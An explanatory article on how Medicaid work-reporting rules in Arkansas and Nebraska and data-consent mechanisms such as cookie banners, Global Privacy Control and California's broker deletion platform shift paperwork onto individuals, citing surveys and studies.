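Checking a person's age once and letting many sites rely on the result would spare adults much of the repeated work. Aylo, the company behind Pornhub, uses checks at the level of the user's device. Burt (2026), in *Aylo’s device-level age checks may not meet ‘highly-effective’ bar*, reports that Ofcom is investigating whether they are good enough for the Online Safety Act. Mistakes in a shared check would also do more harm, since an adult wrongly classed as a child would be shut out of every site that relied on it.

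## Proving work hours to keep health coverage in Arkansas and Nebraska

American states will soon require many people with Medicaid health insurance to show every six months that they work, study or volunteer. Those who don't show it can lose their coverage. Arkansas tried a similar rule in 2018. Congress passed the new one in 2025, and in May 2026 Nebraska became the first state to enforce it. The rule reaches most other states in January 2027.

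The rule covers adults who qualify for Medicaid through its expansion under President Obama's 2010 health law. *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (Associated Press, 2026) puts their number at nearly 20 million. In Nebraska, a single person can earn up to about $22,025 a year and still qualify, according to *Nebraska Medicaid Work Requirements* (Kawamoto and Reigle, 2026), slides by two state officials for enrollees and their advisers.

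People can meet the rule with 80 hours a month of work, volunteering or job training, or by studying at least half-time. They can also earn $580 a month, which is 80 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage of $7.25. Nebraska's minimum wage is $15, so a worker there reaches $580 after about 39 hours. The rule exempts parents of children under 14, pregnant women, people caring for a disabled relative and people who are "medically frail", meaning too ill or disabled to work.

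### From the database to the letter

Nebraska checks new applicants when they apply and existing enrollees at renewal. Applicants must have met the requirement in the month before they applied. Enrollees need only one qualifying month since their last renewal, as ABC 17 News explains.

The state first checks the records it can search itself. Officials look for income in wage, Social Security and credit agency data, and for signs of serious illness in claims from hospitals and doctors. People whom this automatic verification clears may never know that it took place. The state asks everyone else for proof, which they have 30 days to provide, according to PBS's *As states face stricter Medicaid work requirements, Nebraska is an early test*.

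A person who gets the request has to open it, work out whether the rule applies, find out what counts as proof, send the proof and make sure it arrives. Some people will get the request even though they plainly meet the rule. Someone who cleans houses for cash, volunteers at a food bank or looks after a disabled father may not appear in any of the databases, and someone who started a job last week may not be in the wage data yet.

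### Arkansas in 2018 and 2019

In June 2018 Arkansas began requiring people to report 80 hours of activity every month to keep their health coverage, starting with those aged 30 to 49. At first they could report only on a website, which closed from nine at night until seven in the morning. The state added telephone reporting in December. Anyone who missed three months in a calendar year lost coverage and could not return until the following January. By the end of the year Arkansas had removed more than 18,000 people, nearly one in four of those subject to the rule. A federal judge stopped the requirement in March 2019.

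Arkansas also searched its databases. State figures suggest that this cleared between two-thirds and three-quarters of people, depending on the month, which is close to Nebraska's rate today. The people who lost coverage were among the rest. In the autumn of 2018, roughly ten people failed to report enough hours for every one who did.

Sommers, Goldman and colleagues (2019), in *Medicaid Work Requirements*, investigated whether these people had failed to work or had only failed to report their work. They surveyed about 6,000 low-income adults by telephone in Arkansas and in three states without such a rule (Kentucky, Louisiana and Texas), and compared answers from 2016 and late 2018. They also compared Arkansans aged 30 to 49 with younger and older ones, whom the rule did not yet cover. A general change in the job market or in insurance would have shown up in the comparison groups too.

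The share of Arkansans aged 30 to 49 without insurance rose from 10.5 to 14.5 per cent. Employment did not rise relative to the comparison groups. More than 95 per cent of the people the rule targeted already met it or should have been exempt. A third had heard nothing about it, and 44 per cent were unsure whether it applied to them. Lack of internet access was a common reason for not reporting.

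These figures imply that most of the removals were procedural losses. If fewer than 5 per cent of people failed the work test and the state removed nearly 25 per cent, people who failed made up at most about a fifth of those removed, even if the state removed every one of them. This estimate is rough because it compares a survey with official counts. People may also overstate their hours to an interviewer, though they would have to do so by a great deal to change the conclusion. Arkansas officials suggested that some of the people who left had found jobs or other insurance. Some surely had, but that does not explain why the share of people without any insurance rose as it did.

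A second survey followed people through 2019. *Medicaid Work Requirements In Arkansas* (Sommers, Chen and colleagues, 2020) found that most of the lost coverage came back after the court's decision, and that employment had still not increased after 18 months. Of the people aged 30 to 49 who had lost Medicaid in the previous year, half had serious problems paying medical debt, 56 per cent had put off care because of the cost and 64 per cent had put off taking medicines. More than 70 per cent of Arkansans in the survey did not know whether the rule was in force, partly because of the court's decision.

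Gangopadhyaya and Karpman (2025) repeated the comparison using the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which is much larger than the telephone surveys, and again found more people without insurance and no gain in employment. Their study addresses the objection that the telephone surveys were small. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, had reached much the same view of Arkansas in 2022. Supporters of work requirements could also object that Arkansas stopped too early for people to find jobs. That is harder to answer because no state had kept such a rule going for long with so many people under it. New Hampshire suspended its rule in 2019 before removing anyone from coverage.

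### Nebraska's arithmetic

Nebraska has dropped the worst features of the Arkansas design. People whom the databases miss have to send proof twice a year, while Arkansans had to report every month. One month with enough hours meets the requirement, so people with uneven hours are less likely to lose coverage. The state also accepts self-declaration, a signed statement without documents, from many of the people who must respond.

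About 70,000 Nebraskans are subject to the rule. Before the launch, the state expected about 72 per cent of them would not need to do anything, according to KFF Health News' *Trump’s Medicaid Work Mandate Debuting in Nebraska to Much Dismay*. In late July the state's Medicaid director, Drew Gonshorowski, told the health policy podcast Tradeoffs that the rate was about 74 per cent, varying by month. The remaining 26 per cent, about 18,200 people, must act.

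The number of people who lose coverage depends almost entirely on how many of the 18,200 do not respond. If one in ten fails to send proof, 1,820 people lose coverage. If half fail, 9,100 do. At the Arkansas rate of about ten failures for every success, more than 16,000 would. Raising the automatic rate also helps, but slowly, since an increase from 72 to 74 per cent spares only 1,400 people the work of sending proof.

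Gonshorowski expected around 200 people, and probably fewer than 250, to lose coverage on 1 August, the first date anyone could lose it. The advocacy group Nebraska Appleseed, in *MEDICAID Expansion Work Requirements*, counts 533 people who lost coverage through August. If that figure covers two monthly batches of renewals, average losses per batch were slightly above his estimate.

Nebraska published its first data in September. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) counts at least 1,090 people who had lost coverage or whose applications had been denied. The table divides this total using Nebraska Appleseed's count of 533, assuming both figures cover the same period. Only the percentages and the total come directly from Georgetown.

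| | Enrollees at renewal | New applicants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost or refused coverage | 533 | about 557 | 1,090 |
| Share for not supplying information | 92% | 84% | about 88% |
| Procedural losses | about 490 | about 468 | about 958 |
| Other recorded reasons, including failing the work test | about 43 | about 89 | about 132 |

Roughly seven people lost out on coverage over missing information for every one who lost out for another reason. In late November, *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid* (Galewitz, 2026) still found that paperwork was the main cause of Nebraska's coverage losses.

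Losing coverage for procedural reasons does not prove that a person was eligible. Some people ignore a renewal letter because they have moved away, have found a job with insurance, or know that they don't qualify. The Georgetown analysis goes a little too far when it says that people lost coverage because of red tape and not because they weren't working, since nobody found out whether most of them were working. The Arkansas surveys make it likely that many were eligible, as does an estimate in *A Closer Look at Nebraska*, by the health research organisation KFF, that about 65 per cent of the adults without dependent children already worked 80 hours a month or studied.

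A further 4,434 applicants, the largest number in the data, failed to enrol for "any other reason", a category that the state has not explained. Many may have earned too much, but if missing paperwork stopped one in eight of them, the true number of refused applicants would be about double the 557 in the table. None of these figures include people who never applied because they thought the rule excluded them. Nebraska Appleseed says these people are impossible to track.

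### The state's defence

A spokesman for Nebraska's health department told NPR that the rollout "has been very successful" (*Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules*, 2026). He pointed out that 86 per cent of affected applicants had met the rule or qualified for an exclusion, and that 93 per cent of existing enrollees had kept their coverage. Both figures are consistent with the losses above and far better than those from Arkansas.

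If the 533 people who lost their insurance in Nebraska were 7 per cent of those renewing, about 7,600 people had come up for renewal. At the state's rate of automatic clearance, about 2,000 of them had to respond. Around 27 per cent of the people who had to respond may therefore have lost their insurance.

Renewals happen every six months. If 7 per cent of people dropped out each time and nobody returned, about 25 per cent, or some 17,600 of the 70,000, would have gone after two years. ABC 17 News reports that the Urban Institute, a research organisation, expects Nebraska to have between 16,000 and 30,000 fewer people enrolled in 2028. Actual losses at renewal may slow down, because people who have managed one renewal will probably manage the next, and some of those who drop out will apply again. The projections, however, also include people who never get enrolled.

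Gonshorowski argues mainly that a small state with its own computer system can spare most people the paperwork. Nebraska runs its own eligibility system, while most states pay contractors to run theirs, so his staff can add a query for income above $580 themselves. The renewal data support him: of the 2,449 people who renewed because of work or another qualifying activity, 97 per cent met the income test. Federal officials make the same argument. Inquisitr's *CMS lets states delay Medicaid coverage losses over work rule* (2026) quotes Dan Brillman, who runs Medicaid at the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), as saying that a person whose work or exclusion shows up in state data "should not have to track down paperwork to prove it". His statement does not address what should happen to people who qualify but do not show up in the data.

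For these people, Nebraska relies on its letters and staff. Gonshorowski says that officials review every denial several times before sending it. But when someone has not replied, a reviewer can confirm only the lack of a reply. The state sent more than 75,000 letters, 38,000 text messages and 10,000 emails, and advertised on radio and television. When a Tradeoffs producer tested the helpline, she had to call several times before reaching a person, waited about 30 minutes, lost the connection once and had trouble getting help in Spanish. Tradeoffs also cites a survey in which 55 per cent of Medicaid recipients did not know that work requirements were coming.

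Nebraska's staffing has not grown with the work. The governor said in December 2025 that the state would not add workers for the new rule, and in July 2026 he froze hiring across the government. The state did budget $8.2 million over two years for contractors to carry out the Medicaid changes, including the more frequent checks, NPR found. That is about $117 for each person subject to the work rule, not counting their own time.

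Gonshorowski plans to judge the process by the number of appeals, which he calls "the ultimate bellwether". This is a weak test because someone who never opened the first letter may not open the one explaining how to appeal, and someone who thinks the rule excludes them has no reason to appeal. When Tradeoffs' presenter raised this problem, Gonshorowski answered that outreach and calls from staff should prevent wrong decisions from reaching an appeal. Finland's lawmakers similarly relied on citizens' complaints. A better test would be to telephone a random sample of people who lost coverage for not replying and find out how many were eligible.

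He also hopes to use the new data to connect people with job programmes. That might help some of them, but nothing published so far shows whether it has, and in Arkansas the requirement did not raise employment.

The national argument for the rule is partly that it saves money, which Associated Press puts at $300 billion over ten years. KFF Health News cites the Congressional Budget Office's estimate that 4.8 million more people will be uninsured over the same period. The Treasury saves as much when an eligible person loses coverage after missing a letter as when an ineligible person leaves, so a fall in enrolment cannot show that the rule is working as its supporters intend.

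### A signature or a doctor's letter

States disagree most about how people should prove that they are too ill to work. Nebraska tries to avoid asking them for proof by searching medical claims for a serious diagnosis and a sign of severity, such as a hospital stay or a wheelchair order. Gonshorowski considers this fairer than exempting everyone with a diabetes code. But the method is also more likely to miss people who are very ill and have had little treatment so far.

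Eli McCreary of Omaha was 64 when doctors found cancer in his kidney in June 2026. He also had diabetes and a chronic lung disease, and had left a treatment programme for drug addiction in March. NPR reports that his hospital then told him he was no longer insured, and that a call centre told him he had not met the work requirement. He cancelled a scan and other tests, and missed an appointment with a doctor who could not see him for another month. Federal law counts both addiction and serious illness as medical frailty. The case shows how much harm a mistake can do, though not how often such mistakes happen. In the cost formula, L is the month's delay in his cancer care.

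Self-declaration would let someone like McCreary sign a statement about his health. KFF and Georgetown surveyed 43 states and found that 29 planned to use self-declaration, nine were considering it and five did not want it (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, *The New Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Are Here*, 2026). In June 2026 CMS issued a stricter rule than many states had expected. Under the rule, a condition must "significantly impair" a person's ability to work, volunteer or study. States may accept a person's word for this throughout 2027. From 2028 they may accept it only once per enrolment, and must then ask for documents at least every 12 months. Democrats in 25 states have sued.

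Some states will demand documents before 2028. ABC News' *As work requirements kick in for Medicaid* (2026) lists six that will do so from the start: Arkansas, Idaho, Indiana, New Hampshire, North Carolina and Ohio. Jonathan Ingram of the Foundation for Government Accountability, a conservative group that has lobbied for such rules, calls self-declaration "fraud-by-design". Darin Chappell, a Republican legislator in Missouri, accepts that real illness is a good reason not to work, but says people tend to lie about such things.

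There is a real risk that people will lie to Medicaid, as there was when websites let users declare their own age. Lying to Medicaid is riskier for the applicant because it is a crime, although prosecutors seldom bring charges. Demanding documents also creates a problem, as Jennifer Tolbert of KFF points out, because people who need insurance to see a doctor would have to see a doctor before they could get the insurance.

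In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people say they are too ill to work, and 100 of them are lying. If requiring a letter stops all 100 but 15 per cent of the other 900 cannot get one in time, the state refuses 135 ill people to stop 100 liars. If only 5 per cent cannot get one, it refuses 45. To choose between the two methods, the state needs to know how many people lie and how many ill people fail to get a letter, and must decide how much worse one mistake is than the other. Neither side in the dispute has produced those two numbers for this rule.

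Self-declaration removes the need for a payslip or a doctor's letter, but people must still receive the request, understand it and reply. Georgetown described Nebraska's policy as generous, yet found that 92 per cent of the people who lost coverage at renewal had not supplied the information requested. However generous the rules about evidence are, only automatic verification or staff who keep trying to reach people can help those who never reply.

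### The other states

Under the 2025 law, states had to begin enforcing Medicaid work requirements by 1 January 2027. On 13 November 2026, CMS offered them a way to postpone coverage losses, which Landi (2026), in *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months*, describes as an optional grace period through 30 June 2027. States that take it must still check whether people meet the requirements, but they do not deny or end coverage for otherwise eligible people who fail to meet them. CMS says states can use the time to test and improve their systems.

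States have until 11 December 2026 to decide whether to delay enforcing the Medicaid work rules. By 20 November, four had said they would, including Connecticut and California (Casolo, 2026, *4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement*). By 30 November, the Associated Press counted about a dozen. Iowa, whose rule was due to start on 1 December, told the agency it would not use the extra time.

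Nebraska could have started with a period in which nobody would lose coverage. The think tank CBPP noted that CMS had offered this option to states that started early. Arkansas was more cautious this time. Families USA's *Nebraska's Rushed Implementation of Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements* reports that Arkansas planned to start checking in July 2026 without removing anyone until federal law required it. Such a trial lets a state find out how many people fail to reply, and why, while they still have insurance.

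Other states may find automatic verification harder than Nebraska has. Conduent, a contractor that helps several states run Medicaid, told the Associated Press that many states were ready but some were vulnerable because their computer systems were decades old. CBS News reports that six states plan to use AI to process documents and match data. This could shorten the wait for a decision and, if matching improves, reduce requests for proof, but reading documents faster doesn't help people who have none to send.

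Food stamps, now called SNAP, are a warning. The same law extended SNAP's work requirement to more people, including those aged 55 to 64. Participation fell by 14 per cent between June 2025 and August 2026, faster than the Congressional Budget Office had forecast. In Arizona it fell by about half, and state officials blamed their own difficulties in applying the new rules. These totals do not separate people who missed a procedural step from people who no longer qualified.

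Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January, have promised to repeal the Medicaid rule in their first 100 hours, though President Trump could veto the repeal.

### Who loses coverage

Arkansas applied the rule first to people aged 30 to 49, so they were the first at risk of losing coverage. Within that group, people without internet access were at a disadvantage while the website was the only way to report. The monthly deadline was also hard on people with irregular work. A home-care worker like Leyla might work 100 hours in one month and 60 in each of the next three, and lose her coverage after the third short month. In Nebraska, the 100-hour month would be enough for her to keep her coverage at renewal, and she might qualify through the income test even without it.

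Before Nebraska's work requirement started, experts consulted by Good Morning America expected middle-aged adults, people whose first language is not English and people with changing hours to have the most trouble. McCreary's illness and the broken Spanish-language line fit that forecast, but they are single observations. Nebraska's first figures are not broken down by age, disability, language, internet access or type of work, so they cannot confirm it.

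The gap may last. Under the new rule, states must send CMS data on total enrolment, processing times, the outcomes of decisions, and how many people are subject to the requirement and comply with it (KFF 2026). The required data include no breakdown by age, disability or language, though CMS may demand other data. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Tracking Nebraska Implementation of H.R. 1 Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements* reports that Nebraska does not publish its own enrolment figures for the expansion group, and that the federal figures arrive six months late. The private insurers that manage Medicaid for the state learn who has lost coverage much sooner, because they receive the names of the people the state removes. They already have those people's addresses and records of the care they were using.

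## Giving and refusing consent to data use

People who ignore a question about their personal data usually notice no consequence, whereas a Nebraskan who ignores a Medicaid letter may lose health insurance. But questions about data come far more often. Leyla made one choice about her data when she limited the agency's access to her bank records to three months, and the shops, newspapers and apps on her phone ask her to make others every day.

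In Europe, these questions come mostly from two laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, gives organisations several legal grounds for using personal data, including the person's consent. The older ePrivacy Directive requires consent before a website stores most kinds of information on a visitor's device. The best-known example is the cookie, a small file that lets a site or an advertiser recognise a returning browser. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) sets out the exceptions, chiefly cookies that a service strictly needs to work. The United States has no general federal privacy law, and states such as California mostly let companies collect and sell data until the person objects. Doing nothing therefore counts as refusing most cookies in Europe, at least in law, but as permitting most sales of personal data in California.

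Some duties, such as keeping data secure, apply whether or not people consent. But the American legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that privacy law relies mainly on "privacy self-management", which gives people rights and leaves them to weigh the drawbacks and benefits of each use of their data. One reason for leaving the decision to individuals is that people disagree about which uses are acceptable.

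To manage her privacy fully, a person has to read how each site will use her data and find out how to refuse. A site usually records a refusal in a cookie, so she has to refuse again if she deletes her cookies or switches from her laptop to her phone. Data that companies already hold take more work. She has to find out which companies have them, locate the right form, ask for a copy or for deletion, and often prove who she is. European organisations normally have a month to answer and Californian businesses 45 days, and both can extend the deadline. If the copy contains a mistake, she has to dispute it separately.

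### Reading the policies

In about 2007 Aleecia McDonald, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, asked the privacy researcher Lorrie Cranor what would happen if everybody read the privacy policy of every website they visited. *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies* (Tkacik, 2017) recounts that Cranor told her not to be ridiculous, and that the two then worked it out.

An average American in 2008 would have needed about 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day, to read the privacy policy of every website they visited, based on figures in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (McDonald and Cranor, 2008). McDonald and Cranor estimated that the average American visited 1,462 websites a year. They used the policies of the 75 most popular websites and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. The average policy had about 2,500 words, according to ABA Journal's *Want to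 Actually Read Online Privacy Policies?*, and so took ten minutes to read. Since hardly anyone reads every word, they also timed 212 people online as they skimmed policies and answered simple questions about them.

The estimate measures the work that informed consent would require if people took it literally, not the time they spent reading policies. Cranor, who studies privacy policies for a living, told Tkacik that she did not spend 244 hours a year reading them. The estimate is now 18 years old, and both policies and browsing have changed.

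### The refuse button

Most people now encounter consent requests as banners, and researchers have tested how banner design affects people's choices. Utz and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, ran three experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. The first varied the banner's position on the screen. Visitors interacted with the banner most often when it was at the bottom left, where 37.1 per cent did so. In every version, more people accepted cookies than declined them.

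Later findings conflict on whether the position of a consent banner affects people's choices. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on privacy regulation, mentions a study of mostly American participants in which position made no significant difference. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) found that on desktop computers a pop-up at the bottom left led to more refusals than a bar along the bottom. On phones there was no difference, probably because either banner covers much of the screen.

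People consent to data use more often when a banner hides the refuse button. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens and colleagues (2020) showed different consent banners to 40 people as they browsed. Removing "reject all" from the first page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. This is a large effect from a small sample, but *SoK* gives a similar range of 20 to 30 points across experiments.

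A bigger and more realistic experiment found a smaller effect on acceptance. In *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025), 563 American Chrome users installed an extension that put a randomly chosen banner on the websites they visited. Where it could, the extension passed the person's choice on to the site, so the choice had real consequences. Participants first visited 20 assigned websites and then browsed as usual for a week. The table covers that week and omits the few people who accepted only some cookies. Its figures add the estimated effect of each design to the results for a neutral banner.

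| Banner design | Accepted all | Rejected all | Closed the banner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 61% | 14% | 22% |
| "Reject all" hidden behind a click | 66% | 5% | 24% |
| "Accept all" hidden behind a click | 18% | 23% | 52% |
| "Accept all" placed first | 65% | 14% | 18% |
| "Accept all" first, other options greyed out | 64% | 12% | 20% |
| "Reject all" placed first | 61% | 16% | 20% |

Hiding the refuse button cut refusals by about two thirds but raised acceptance by only five points. Colours and order had little effect. The results may differ from the earlier experiment's because the close button gave people another way out, or because the sample was American. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) also warns that participants may share more in an experiment because they trust researchers to protect them, and that years of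 banners have trained people to click "accept".

Users can easily misjudge what closing a cookie banner does. In *Designing Consent*, 52.2 per cent of participants thought that it rejected cookies and only 21.7 per cent thought that it accepted them, but most American websites treat it as acceptance. On the banners in *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms*, closing seems to have counted as refusal, so the same click can have opposite effects on different sites.

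Refusing cookies has become easier. *Circumvention by design* (2020) counted the clicks needed to refuse all cookies on 300 news websites and found between one and 17, with half of the sites requiring 10 to 12. Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, replayed archived pages from 11,364 European websites and found that the share complying with the requirement for a "reject all" button rose from 2.94 per cent in 2018 to 30.66 per cent in 2024. Countries with more active regulators did better. France's regulator fined Google and Meta in December 2021 for making refusal harder than acceptance, after which Google changed its banners across the EU. Website owners made most of the improvements themselves, with little contribution from the companies that supply ready-made banners.

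In the newest count, from May 2026, Clarke and Mehrnezhad (2026) visited 2,061 websites from Britain (*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility*). About half showed a banner. Of those banners, 33 per cent had no direct way to refuse and another 17 per cent had one but made it less prominent. These sites were more popular and more international than the European ones in the archive, which may explain why more of them offered a way to refuse.

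Refusing consent does not always stop the tracking. Clarke and Mehrnezhad cite a study of 97,000 European websites in which 65.4 per cent of those with a reject option still placed analytics or advertising cookies after a refusal. The choice does make some difference, since in their own measurements accepting increased tracker activity fivefold on average. Visitors cannot see these effects, so they cannot tell on which sites refusing was worth the effort.

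### Hours a year

The time people spend on consent banners depends on how many they see, how many they answer and how long each answer takes. The European Commission assumes that a person visits 100 websites a month, that 85 per cent of them show a banner, and that each banner takes 3.5 seconds. It took the first two figures from the blog of the company Legiscope, which assumed five seconds per banner in its own estimate.

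Better inputs are available for most of this estimate. Participants in *Designing Consent* visited 53 different websites a week, or 2,756 a year, and spent 7.34 seconds on a neutral banner. *ConsentDiff at Scale* (2025) found banners in 76.1 per cent of its monthly snapshots of European sites. At that rate, 2,756 site visits would produce about 2,100 banners a year. The share of banners that people answer is the least certain input. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which 68 per cent of visitors ignored or closed the banner, while about 31 per cent accepted, refused or opened the settings. Participants in the American experiment closed 26 per cent of banners and answered the rest.

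| Assumptions | Banners a year | Share answered | Seconds per answer | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 1,020 | 100% | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Few answers | 2,100 | 31% | 7.34 | 1.3 |
| Many answers | 2,100 | 74% | 7.34 | 3.2 |
| Refusing everywhere | 2,100 | 100% | 7.34, plus 4.07 on a third of sites | 5.1 |

The last row describes someone who refuses on every site and has to open the settings menu on the 33 per cent of banners without a direct way to refuse. Farronato and colleagues found that opening the settings added about four seconds. The rows with 2,100 banners are too high for people who return to the same websites every week, because most sites remember an answer for a while. These rows also leave out the time it takes to close a banner, which makes them slightly too low. One to three hours a year is a reasonable estimate for most Europeans, far less than 244 hours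 because people don't read the privacy policies.

The European Commission estimates the EU-wide total at 334 million hours a year, worth €11.2 billion at average wages. Since most browsing happens in free time, it values each hour at 30 to 70 per cent of the wage and reports a cost of €3.36 billion to €5.6 billion, but 70 per cent of €11.2 billion is €7.84 billion. Elsewhere it expects 200 million people to save €500 million a year by setting their preferences once, but that figure matches the 50 million people in its table. For 200 million, its method gives about €2 billion. Euronews (2026) calls the productivity estimate slightly inflated. The arithmetic errors make the burden look smaller, but the total is based on a company's blog, so it is weak evidence that the burden is either large or small.

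None of these sums includes the second half of the cost formula, which is the loss when somebody gives up. Leyla could calculate what she loses by not getting a rent subsidy, but nobody can tell her what she loses when an advertiser learns which websites she reads.

### Whether individuals should decide

In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), Solove argues that people don't read notices, misunderstand many that they do read, and judge distant risks badly. Clearer notices might help with these problems, but not with the others he describes, which affect even a patient expert. There are too many organisations to deal with one at a time. A company can combine facts that seem harmless separately and reveal something private, and nobody can foresee these combinations when they consent. The harm may come years later, from a company the person has never heard of.

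In an industry survey quoted by the European Commission, 54 per cent of users often accepted all cookies, and 26 per cent rejected them all, just to reach the page. Klonick (2025), in *Ban Cookie Banners*, thinks that banners are actively harmful because meaningless clicking makes people cynical about consent and used to surveillance.

Defenders of consent reply that if the law no longer requires it, somebody else has to decide for people. Some people like personalised advertising, or would rather give a newspaper their data than their money, and a ban would override their preference. Solove's "consent dilemma" is that consent often fails to give people control, while the rules that might replace it would take choices away from them.

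People differ in what they want, so no single rule would suit everyone. Farronato and colleagues used a statistical model to sort their participants into three types. About 45 per cent mostly wanted to accept cookies, 18 per cent strongly disliked sharing data, and 37 per cent leaned towards accepting but were more willing to adjust the settings. Fewer than 4 per cent said they were unsure what cookies do.

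However, the same data weaken the case for asking on every website. Differences between people were more than five times as large as differences between sites, so one answer per person would capture most of what people want. In the survey, 62.4 per cent preferred to set their choice in the browser. Compared with current American practice, the best possible banner would be worth an estimated $0.60 per user per week. Clearing up the confusion over closing the banner would add an estimated $0.20, and replacing banners with one browser setting would add an estimated $3.70 more, nearly all of it from saved time.

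These estimates treat people's choices, corrected for mistakes about the close button, as a guide to what is good for them. They also leave out how one person's sharing affects others. Solove would say that someone who clicks "accept" cannot know what will happen to the data. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that repeated questions waste time than that accepting cookies benefits people. A legislature may decide to remove the choice for some uses. Maryland's privacy law, for example, bans the sale of sensitive data, such as health information, even with the person's consent.

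### One choice instead of many

Global Privacy Control (GPC) is the simplest way to avoid repeated refusals. The user turns on a setting in a browser such as Firefox, Brave or DuckDuckGo, or installs an extension. The browser then sends every website it visits a signal that the user objects to the sale or sharing of their data. The user has to do this once per browser, on each device.

Every major browser adopted an earlier signal, Do Not Track, but it failed because no law required websites to obey it. Global Privacy Control (GPC) has legal force in parts of the United States. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of web tracking, California's 2022 settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora established that ignoring GPC breaks the state's privacy law. *Technical Report* (2025) lists California, Colorado, Connecticut and New Jersey as states that required businesses to respect the signal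 in November 2025. From January 2027, California will also require browsers to offer a setting that sends such a signal. This requirement could matter more than any court case, because Chrome and Safari have so far not had such a setting built in.

The evidence on whether websites obey the signal is less encouraging. *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent* (2025) examined the websites of American banks and found 64 that respected the signal, while 1,454 allowed other companies' cookies. Federal law exempts much of what banks do from state privacy rules, so many of them may have been acting legally. *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?* (2025) cites a finding that turning on the signal reduced "intractable" cookies by 30 per cent on average, and that refusing cookies in consent banners on later visits could remove a further 32 per cent. Users who want that further reduction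 would still have to respond to the banners themselves.

Websites usually send visitors' data to advertisers with a signal recording each visitor's consent choice. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) criticises this design because it relies on advertisers to discard the data of people who opted out. In *One String to Rule Them All*, Aziz and Wilson (2026) traced these signals through the Global Privacy Platform, an advertising industry standard. They found that websites applied the standard inconsistently, that some opt-outs never reached advertisers, and that advertisers did not respect others.

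The European Commission proposed something similar in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a bill to simplify EU digital law. People would have set their preferences once, in the browser or in the EU's planned digital identity wallet, and websites would have had to follow them. According to PPC Land, a news site about online advertising, the duty on websites would have started after 24 months and the one on larger browser makers after 48. News organisations and other media services would have been exempt, because the Commission thought they needed to ask for consent to the advertising that funds their work. The proposal also required sites to let people refuse with a single click and forbade them to ask again for six months.

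The national governments removed the browser signal from their version of the bill in June 2026. Publishers had opposed it, and some companies feared that it would give a few browser makers too much power. The privacy group noyb published a Google paper lobbying against the signal and said that the governments' decision would leave Europeans making "billions of clicks per year". BEUC (2026), which represents consumer organisations, had called the signal one of the few parts of the bill that simplified anything for consumers. In noyb's *Open Letter* (2026), 19 organisations, businesses and academics asked in September for the signal to be restored.

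The governments agreed their full position on 21 October without it. According to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026), the position still includes six purposes for which a site need not ask for consent, such as counting its audience, and a four-month wait before a site can ask again after a refusal. If someone always refuses, a site could thus ask them three times a year, where the Commission would have allowed two. The exemptions should reduce the number of banners, partly by removing people's choice. None of this is law, and the two sides can negotiate only after the European Parliament settles its own position, which KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) expects in February 2027.

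California's deletion platform covers data already held by data brokers, firms that sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. More than 500 brokers have registered with the state. Before the platform opened in January 2026, a Californian had to write to each one to request deletion. If each request took ten minutes, 500 requests would take 83 hours.

Now she proves that she lives in California, enters her name, date of birth, postcode, email addresses and telephone numbers, and sends one request to every registered broker. Since August 2026, brokers have had to collect these requests at least every 45 days, delete matching records and keep deleting new data about the same person. Brokers that don't comply risk a fine of $200 per request per day. Well over 100,000 people signed up within weeks of the launch, in a state of about 39 million.

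Of the three schemes, the platform saves the most work per person, but it doesn't cover shops and apps that collected a person's data from her directly, public records such as property registers, or much of what credit bureaus hold. Because it depends on data matching, a broker that has only an old email address for her may not find her unless she remembers to enter it. She also has to pass an identity or residency check first, so she may have trouble asking companies to delete her data if her documents don't match each other.

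### Objecting to AI training

Social media users now also have to opt out if they do not want their data used to train AI. In May 2025 Meta began training its AI models on public posts by adults in the EU without asking for their consent. It relied on what the GDPR calls legitimate interest, which lets a company use personal data unless the person objects or their interests outweigh the company's. A German court refused to stop Meta. LinkedIn followed in November 2025 with a setting that was on by default.

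A Facebook user who wanted to object had to notice Meta's message among many others, open the form and submit it. Users with unlinked accounts had to repeat this for each one. Objecting before the start date kept existing posts out of the training. A later objection applies only to later training, because a company cannot easily remove a post from a model already trained on it. An objection also does not cover a photograph of the user that a friend posts publicly, because that post belongs to the friend's account. Meta offers no comparable form to users in the United States.

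The Digital Omnibus may make this arrangement permanent. KIberblick reports that the governments' text would expressly allow companies to develop and run AI systems on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. Many companies already do this, but its legality has been disputed. Websites would still need Europeans' consent for most advertising cookies, while AI companies could train on their posts until they found and submitted the form to object.

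### Who has more to do

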